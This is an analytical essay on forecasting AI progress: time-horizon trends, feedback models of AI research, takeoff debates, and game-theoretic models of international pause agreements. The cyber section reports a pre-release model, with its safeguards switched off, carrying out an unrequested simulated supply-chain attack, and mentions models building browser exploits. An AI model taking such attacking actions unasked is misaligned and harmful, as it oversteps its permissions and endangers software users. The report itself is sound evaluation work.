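METR updated its time horizon measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to a second-hand summary, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

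Ordinary research work also gives shorter horizons than METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure, the 50% horizon in October was probably under four hours, well below the 12 hours that METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the usual extrapolations predict.

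Naam is probably right about the level of the horizon. Its growth is less clear, because OpenAI's agents completed a larger share of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At that success rate, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. As on METR's suite, progress can be fast at low reliability and slow at high reliability.

One unusual version of the measure, the length of task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning, did rise far above its trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates this horizon at roughly 8 minutes to an hour for Astra, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A horizon of 8 minutes would be more than a year ahead of that forecast, and 30 minutes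 would be over three years ahead. This is one of the better candidates for a real jump, but the evidence comes from a single model that was near the test's ceiling.

### Cyber results above the trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured faster progress than the general indices show. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on AISI's cyber tasks. It also estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, close to METR's own estimate for the period since 2023.

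In September AISI reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, had carried out a simulated attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the models to attack those targets, so the higher rate could mean that Astra was more capable, more inclined to try, or both.

Threshold effects are plausible in hacking because an attack usually needs several steps to work in a row, and a partly successful one may gain nothing. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed on Chrome, though they think it could work with a stronger model or better prompting. A model improvement too small to noticeably change Epoch's general index could therefore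 expose Chrome's users all at once.

### Rival curves

Researchers have fitted several curves to METR's time horizon data. With an exponential curve, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. An S-curve starts off the same way, but growth later slows and levels off.

The two are very hard to tell apart in time to be useful. If an S-curve's early doubling time is *d* days, then *t* days after its turning point

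$$\frac{\text{exponential curve}}{\text{S-curve}} = 1 + 2^{t/d}$$

With a doubling time of 131 days, the exponential is only 1.1 times as high as the other curve a year before the turning point, twice as high at the turning point, and 7.9 times as high a year later. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is 2.3 times the lower end of its interval, so one measurement at the turning point can't show which curve the horizon is on. A forecaster would also adjust the exponential to fit the data, which narrows the gap further.

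*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models up to November 2025 and found a turning point on 6 June 2025. The curve's squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison unfairly favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the models with the longest horizons have the most influence on the fit. A 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, which gives a squared error of 324, whereas a 100% error on GPT-4's four-minute horizon gives 16.

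Later models fit the simple S-curve poorly. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point with a time horizon of 214 minutes on METR's newer suite, so a curve through that value would level off below about seven hours. METR has since estimated horizons of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model that multiplies two S-curves. The curve for base models reached its turning point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning, which developers added through post-training, is projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The product of such curves can look exponential for as long as new technologies take over from those that are slowing down. In this model, progress levels off if no new technology follows reasoning.

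This model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026. METR's original chart ended in May, two months too early to test it. Later evidence points against an early plateau, because Epoch's index reached new records in September and November and METR's November update still found exponential growth on some tasks. But Ge and colleagues fitted a different measure from either of these, and a defender of the model could always say that another breakthrough had started a third S-curve. Ge and colleagues think that people who know the field have to judge the prospect of such a breakthrough, because curve-fitting can't.

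*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, and expects slower growth again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. A developer that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold within a year by taking chips from other work, but one that already uses half can at most double it without more chips. On this view, the fast growth since 2024 came partly from using up an overhang.

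*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes the "jolting" hypothesis, that the acceleration of AI capability is itself increasing. This would make the third derivative of capability positive. Orban tested his method for detecting such jolts only on simulated data. It detected 95% of jolts with a 5% false alarm rate when noise was low, and 85% with a 15% false alarm rate when noise was high.

A positive third derivative can't distinguish jolting from ordinary exponential growth. If capability is $e^{kt}$, its third derivative is $k^3e^{kt}$, which is positive whenever capability is growing. Shrinking doubling times are the more useful prediction, and Orban notes that they require more than a positive third derivative. METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days fit this prediction, but a single speed-up around 2024 would produce the same sequence.

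The next table starts each curve from 12 hours in February 2026. The 10% shrinkage is an invented example of jolting.

| Curve | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 131 days | 83 hours | 570 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 89 days | 206 hours | 3,500 hours |
| Jolting, starting at 131 days, with each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 103 hours | 2,550 hours |
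| Two S-curves | Levelling off since mid-2026 | Little further growth |

After one year, the jolting curve is only 24% above the exponential with the same starting rate, a gap far smaller than the error in one measurement. The two exponentials differ by a factor of 2.5, so a one-year forecast depends more on which past months are used for the fit than on whether growth is accelerating. All the growing curves pass 30 hours, the length of the longest task in METR's original suite, well before the end of the year.

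Longer tasks would help with that, but the result would still depend on the units. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's horizon. The same progress therefore looks steady in index points, where Orban's third derivative would be about zero, and exponential in hours, where it would be positive. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. If he is right, the data can show that one model is better than another and that a measure has departed from its past trend, but not that capability itself is growing exponentially.

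## Models of feedback and thresholds in AI research

To study what would make AI progress speed up or stall, researchers build models of AI research in which better AI helps produce the next improvement. Fitting curves to past scores can't show these causes. The models also bear on an older argument about how much warning people will get before AI becomes very powerful.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

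The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expect AI to transform the world quickly, but they disagree about what the years just before that will look like.

Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that slightly less powerful AI will come before very powerful AI and will have visible effects. Many companies want to make money from AI, so they will use a system that does a job fairly well long before anyone has one that does it brilliantly. Yudkowsky expects key abilities to arrive with little warning. He thinks a system may be of limited use until it has the last missing piece, and that regulation and slow-moving firms may stop even useful systems from changing the economy much before then.

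Yudkowsky often cites human evolution as evidence that AI capabilities could jump suddenly. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so a little selection for that ability could have a huge effect. He argues that AI companies have been trying to build useful systems all along, and so have probably left fewer easy gains of this kind.

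Christiano made his view testable by predicting that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year today and has never come close to 19%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also recorded forecasts in early 2022 on whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, which is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since he had thought it at least twice as likely. But a Google DeepMind system had missed a gold medal by one point the year before, which fits Christiano's expectation that slightly weaker systems come first.

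The economic evidence is mixed too. Companies are selling AI on an enormous scale before it can do everything people do, as Christiano predicted. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, so someone watching only economic output would have had very little warning so far.

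### Continuous growth can be very fast

People who argue about takeoff often fail to distinguish a jump to human-level AI from fast growth after it. AI could reach human level gradually and then improve a thousandfold in a year, or reach it in one surprising step and then improve slowly because there aren't enough chips.

"Continuous" progress means only that AI passes through every intermediate level, however briefly. If AI's research output doubled every week, it would grow from a hundredth of human researchers' output to a hundred times their output in about three months, without any jump. A government that needs a year to pass a law would gain almost nothing from the growth being smooth.

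### Automating the last few tasks

Smooth progress in automation can also produce a surge in the speed of research. Suppose that AI makes a share *f* of the work on a project instant, while the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes 1 − *f* of its original time, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Days left of a 100-day project | Speed-up |
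|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 98% | 2 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

If a research project takes 100 days, automating the first 1% of the work saves one day and hardly changes the speed. Going from 98% to 99% also saves one day, but it doubles the speed because the remaining time falls from two days to one. If the automated share rose by one percentage point a month, research would speed up very little for years and then enormously within a few months.

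Real AI takes time to do its share of the work. If it works ten times as fast as people, that time is *f*/10, so automating 99% of the work gives a speed-up of 9.2 instead of 100, and automating all of it gives only 10. A surge as large as those in the table therefore requires AI that is extremely fast and can do almost all of the work.

The share *f* is the fraction of a project's total time, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its AI research would imply a speed-up of only 1.35 times, even if all that work had become instant. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long AI timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. By the formula, automating half of the work could at most double the speed, but each further step would then increase the speed much more than the earlier ones.

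### Each doubling and the next

The formula for *f* leaves out feedback from better AI to faster research. A second calculation shows when that feedback makes progress accelerate. It assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software quality is how much research those chips can do, and *r* is the number of times quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

1. To double quality once, researchers have to multiply their cumulative effort by $2^{1/r}$.
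2. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips supply twice as much AI labour.
4. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the rest follow from *r*.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
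|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 87 months | 295 months |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 48 months | 75 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 34 months | 40 months |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, because the extra AI labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research, and slows when *r* is below 1. A fairly small difference in *r* has a large effect over time, since ten doublings take about 25 years at 0.8 and six years at 1.2. The effect would be hard to see at first, because the second doubling takes 14.3 months at 0.8 and 10.7 months at 1.2.

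Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the same test in Forethought's 2025 report on a software intelligence explosion and find that *r* could plausibly be above 1.

The value of *r* is very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.6 times as long.

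Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort, and both are hard to measure. For programs that recognise images, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, holding performance fixed, estimated 16 months. Using the slower figure instead of the faster one would reduce an estimate of *r* from 3 to about 1.7. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, blame flawed data and models for much of the disagreement among experts.

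Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times, drawing its inputs at random from ranges of values. Each run started when AI could fully automate AI research. They assumed software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits, and counted each tenfold gain as a year of ordinary progress.

| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
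|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Davidson and Houlden spread their draws of *r* evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of them above 1. They also say the estimate of the remaining efficiency gains involves a fair amount of guesswork.

A burst of progress can happen even if *r* is below 1. Suppose that software has been doubling once a year, that *r* is 0.8, and that full automation makes research eight times faster on the first day. The next ten doublings would then take 37 months, compared with 295 without the initial speedup. Software would make ten years of progress at the old rate in about three years, even though each doubling would take longer than the one before.

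### Chips and slow experiments

Both calculations treat research as labour, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold with the same chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments.

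How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from the choices of leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If chips become cheap relative to researchers and companies respond by buying many more chips per researcher, chips and researchers are probably good substitutes. They were good substitutes in one version of the model, but in another, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models, each was of little use without the other. The first result leaves room for an intelligence explosion on existing chips, while the second mostly rules it out.

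Better algorithms may also need more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that the algorithms used in pre-training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If many new ideas help only models larger than anyone has yet trained, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of ideas they could use. But companies have had good reason to look for ideas that work at large scale, because they have been expanding their computing power. If they could get no new chips, they might look for ideas that don't need more computing power.

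Better researchers could ease the compute shortage by choosing more informative experiments or learning more from small ones. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company needs a quarter of the compute to train a model of the same quality, it can run four such experiments where it used to run one, or finish a four-month training run in one month. The shortage could still limit progress eventually.

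The time an experiment takes sets another limit. With *r* at 1.2, the calculated doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into 110 months, which would make quality infinite. Nobody expects that, so the formula must stop working before then. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, traces the problem to the generation time, which is the time an improvement takes to go once around the loop and start helping with the next improvement.

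If each generation takes at least three months, quality can become very high but never infinite, however large the improvement in each generation. If each generation takes half as long as the last, even equal improvements add up without limit in a finite time, because infinitely many generations fit into two years when the first takes 12 months. Ord concludes that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, which no physical process of training and testing can do.

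This still leaves room for software to improve a lot. Starting from the same 12 months per doubling, software would have to become about 4,000 times better if *r* is 1.2, or 16 times better if *r* is 2, before a doubling took less than three months. After that, a new doubling would be due before the previous one had started to help. Ord also shows that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity, a possibility that the usual formulas leave out. He adds that these models mostly describe AI becoming cheaper to run rather than more intelligent, so they may understate the effects of feedback.

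### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes feedback with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person. Here, an improvement in AI's research ability has to lead to further improvements that more than replace it:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

- *a* is how strongly better AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
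- *χ* is the share of that gain that survives review, testing, training and deployment.
- *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder.

A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when *R* is above 1 and fades when *R* is below 1. With invented values of 3 for *a*, 0.5 for *χ* and 2 for *σ*, *R* is 0.75. If the company cleared its queue of unreviewed code and *χ* rose to 0.8, *R* would pass the critical value and reach 1.2, even with no more capable a model.

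Outsiders would probably not notice *R* passing 1, because growth speeds up gradually and at first looks like ordinary progress. In the basic model, buying more chips or hiring more people can also produce much faster growth without changing *R*. The length of a development cycle limits how quickly the feedback shows. If *R* is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra progress from an improvement can double at most once every six months.

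Several AI labs can also cross the critical value together. Suppose each of two labs has an *R* of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from what the other publishes. Neither would reach 1 alone, but the combined figure is 1.1.

Feedback below the critical value still brings dates forward. If each improvement leads to another half its size, the chain dies out, but the total comes to twice the original improvement. Burtsev's scenarios show this cumulative effect. Years are counted from 2026, and the highest values of *R* follow from his formula.

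| Scenario | Highest *R* | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak feedback | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Just above critical | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Weak feedback brings human-level AI forward by about 2.7 years and superintelligence by about 22 years, even though *R* stays well below 1. In the next scenario, *R* is above 1 for a while but falls below it before AI reaches human level. The lead gained in that time remains. *R* falls in every scenario because research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can do. A major new idea could raise that limit and start another period of growth.

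These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the first one to match expert surveys and chose the strength of feedback, which nobody has measured, to produce different kinds of growth. The 22-year gain is large partly because his baseline leaves 72 years between human-level AI and superintelligence. But in his model, any feedback that adds to research productivity makes AI arrive sooner, whatever those numbers are and whether or not the feedback can sustain itself.

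### The automated coder

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, split the loop into stages. The first major milestone in their AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, is an automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire programming staff.

Before then, people and AI share the coding. The model uses their combined labour and the company's compute to calculate how many experiments the company can run. It then adds research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from the results. The number of experiments and research taste together determine how fast software improves, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Better software makes the AI better at coding and, in time, improves its taste.

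Research therefore still takes time after coding is automated. The company can get any program it wants written, but it has to wait for chips and rely on people to decide what to try until AI's judgment is good enough. This matches the experience of companies that gave their programmers AI tools and got much more code but only slightly more finished software.

The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, so it needs an assumption about how long a horizon that coder must have. METR's original tasks take people 30 hours at most, while programmers at an AI company maintain projects for months or years. If the horizon doubles every 131 days from its February 2026 level of 12 hours, it would reach a month of working time in about 1.4 years and a year of working time in about 2.7. Choosing between those two requirements moves the milestone by more than a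 year, and no existing test shows which is more accurate. The model also allows each doubling to be faster than the last, which makes the milestone arrive earlier.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, try to estimate the present strength of the loop. They multiply three quantities:

$$\text{loop strength} = \text{return to research} \times \text{effort per index point} \times \text{index points per unit of efficiency}$$

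The first factor is similar to *r*. They put it at 1 because AI algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while the inputs to research also roughly tripled. The third factor comes from Epoch's index, which rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of efficiency on a natural logarithmic scale, or 4.5 points per doubling. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the factors is above 1, so each index point would have to add more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

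The second quantity is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that is right,

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09,$$

or 9% per index point, and the loop strength is 0.56. With people and chips held constant, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 35% longer than the last.

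This result is less certain than it looks. The next table applies the formula to some of the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The productivity gains of 1.4 and 2 come from a METR survey of technical workers. The tenfold figure is an estimate of yearly efficiency gains across all AI software, not just pre-training.

| Productivity gain from AI | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if it grows tenfold |
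|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only one of the six combinations is above 1. It uses the highest estimate for both quantities, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Making people four times as productive also increases research effort less than fourfold, because research needs chips as well as people. If staff account for a third of the cost, then under a standard economic formula the increase is the cube root of four, about 1.6.

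However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest improvements may matter more than the early ones. Suppose the first 12 index points doubled researchers' productivity and the last four doubled it again. Each of those last four would have added about 17%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR (2026), where two of them are researchers, calls the calibration "very loose" in a note on the work.

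Other signs point to stronger feedback. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth shows how much the company expects to gain from AI labour, but it doesn't measure the actual gains so far.

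The acceleration could also be short or limited to certain tasks. AI helps most where a program can easily check the result, such as making code run faster on a chip. If that code already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Progress would speed up briefly and then be limited by the parts of research that AI doesn't help with, just as automating half of a project can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate soon on tasks that are easy to check, including mathematics and software, than on everything people do for a living.

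Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own AI progress. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up doesn't contradict this, because its uncertainty range extends well below two. Neither finding measures feedback directly. More chips and staff could also have sped up progress, and a feedback loop that had only just passed the critical value might not have had a visible effect yet.

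Ramez Naam, a critic of the well-known AI charts, doubts that an intelligence explosion is under way. He points to slow gains at 80% reliability. These matter for feedback because a company has to check the work of an agent that fails one time in five, and the time people spend checking keeps much of the gain from faster agents from reaching the next model. But OpenAI's agents now complete far more of the company's research tasks than they did in March, so Naam's evidence is stronger against the claim that feedback is strong today than against the claim that it will become strong within a few years.

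## Models of a pause and a restart

The models of feedback assume that companies never stop doing AI research. If governments agreed to halt it, chips and ideas would keep accumulating while capability stood still. This overhang would matter during the halt as well as after it, because a country that secretly broke the agreement would have more chips and ideas to use every month.

### A year's work in seven months

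Suppose that two countries agree to pause, and that the one behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement on the first day. Research capacity, the amount of research a country can do in a month, doubles every year. After *p* years of pausing, the country behind has $2^p$ times as much capacity, but the work it needs to do hasn't changed. Catching up then takes

$$12 \times \log_2\left(1 + 2^{-p}\right) \text{ months.}$$

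The country catches up 7.0 months after a one-year pause and 3.9 months after a two-year pause. Doubling the capacity doesn't quite halve the time, because capacity also grows during the catch-up period, and a shorter period benefits less from that growth.

An observer comparing the two countries' best models would see the same gap throughout the pause. But if inspectors needed five months to notice a violation, the time left to respond before the violator caught up would shrink from seven months at the start of the pause to two months after a year. If the violation began after two years, the violator would catch up before anyone noticed.

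Short pauses build very little overhang. At this rate, a two-week pause like OpenAI's in 2026 adds less than 3% to research capacity. After a five-year pause, capacity would be 32 times as high, and 12 months of work would take about 16 days. Real training runs take longer than 16 days, so the formula exaggerates the effect of very long pauses.

### A leader and a follower

The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds the knowledge that a follower picks up from the leader. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 for an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to 1 for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's progress is

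$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}$$

*K* is the leader's compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share the leader spends on making models more capable. $\phi(F)$ is how much the current model helps with research, and it rises tenfold as *F* goes from 0 to 1. Compute quadruples every year, but the pace of research grows with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year, as in the simplified calculation. At full speed, the leader gets from *F* = 0 to *F* = 1 in 18 months.

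The follower has two sources of progress:

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a\,2^{t/12}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

The first term is the follower's own research, where *a* sets its initial speed and *t* is in months. The second is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and stops once the follower catches up. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap narrows, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

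The last column below shows a follower that is also six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and gets nothing from diffusion.

| Months into the pause | Simplified calculation | Gan's main follower | Follower with equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months to catch up | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 1.2 |

The main follower's times fall more slowly than the simplified ones because diffusion is assumed not to grow with the follower's compute. That assumption may be too favourable to a pause. Reproducing another developer's methods also takes chips, so a follower with much more compute could probably copy faster, which would bring the true times closer to the simplified ones.

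### When monitoring costs too much

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to keep the agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If monitoring catches it in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0.

Monitoring detects a secret advance at a random time, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance that it finds nothing during a response window of *w* months is $e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay if

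$$e^{-mw}(3.2 - 1.0) \le 2.5 - 1.0, \quad \text{so} \quad mw \ge 0.383.$$

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. The highest rate they will pay for is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556, and the shortest window that still works is

$$\frac{0.383}{0.0556} = 6.89 \text{ months.}$$

Gan calls this the critical window. The main follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

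With these payoffs, the minimum monitoring needed to deter a secret advance at the start of the pause would have only a 32% chance of detecting it in time. That wouldn't reassure a government that cares mainly about preventing a violation.

The follower with equal compute needs only 4.4 months even on the first day, so an agreement could never start. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the main follower. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to about 3.4 months and an agreement could start, but the agreement would stop being worthwhile after about five months by Gan's formula.

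### Dates built on assumed stakes

Gan took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project and chose illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones affect the result.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, near the end of a 36-month pause |
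| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The other country takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 60% of the control after a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| Full-speed progress from 0 to 1 takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

In the model, being overtaken during the pause is also a serious loss. But even if the main follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the top level first, at month 39.6. The result therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

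Gan assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race when calculating the payoffs. The rest of the model is based on a scenario in which that risk is 80%, and with that figure an agreement is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a violator go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable.

These choices affect the dates much more than they affect the result that catch-up time shrinks. That result holds whenever compute keeps growing and the follower does at least some research of its own.

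### Setting the limit by breakout time

Many proposals for a pause would freeze capability at some level or cap the size of training runs. A proposal published online in September 2026 would instead set the limit by breakout time, which is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to reach a dangerous capability starting from whatever the agreement permits. Under the proposal, that time should be at least two to three years. The dangerous capabilities include AI that can fully automate its own improvement and AI that can help people carry out biological attacks.

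The author mainly wants to be confident of having one year, but expects large errors in any estimate. If the true time is a third of the estimate, a three-year target still leaves a year, while a one-year target leaves four months.

Meeting the target might require going back to weaker models. The author thinks that at the current pace AI is only one to two years from fully improving itself, and so leans towards destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. The starting point would still be no lower than the best models that anyone can already download, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leading ones.

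The agreement could also lengthen breakout time by limiting how many chips each developer holds. Some limit looks necessary, because if research capacity kept doubling every year, a three-year breakout time would shrink to one year after about 2.8 years of pausing. The author wants regulators to tighten the limits as circumstances change.

The proposal is modeled on the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. The author thinks AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment because each AI advance speeds up the next, while every pound of enriched uranium takes the same amount of work.

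A better AI model can help build its successor, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more. But the work needed to bring a pound of uranium to weapons grade depends heavily on the starting material, and uranium already enriched to 60% needs very little more. For both uranium and AI, the last stretch can be much quicker than the first, so a limit set just below the danger level leaves very little time to respond once someone crosses it.

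Measuring breakout time is the harder problem for AI, because nobody can calculate how much research separates GPT-6 from an AI that improves itself. With uranium, inspectors can weigh the material and test its enrichment, and engineers can then calculate how long a given set of centrifuges would need to enrich enough for a bomb. An AI agreement would also need to state exactly where breakout time ends.

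### Limits on training and research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, have drafted a treaty with numerical limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead it. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

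| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

Developers already use more compute than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek R1 took about four times the limit, according to Scher and colleagues. A developer that can perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, as in the earlier example of copying a model, would reach the limit in about five hours.

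Better methods would also add to the overhang. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If this continued for five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of

$$3^5 = 243.$$

A permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could then produce a model that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. The draft therefore restricts research into more capable general AI as well as large training runs. Restricting research is much more intrusive, but without it the agreement would have to cut its compute limit by two-thirds every year to keep capability from rising.

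Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that keeping existing chips would make breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft lets countries keep the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and relies on verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time.

### Slowing down one country's companies

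A government could also slow its own companies before it has a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for doing this. Gan tested similar rules in a model where a foreign rival keeps racing. In that model, the chance of catastrophe without any rule is 80%.

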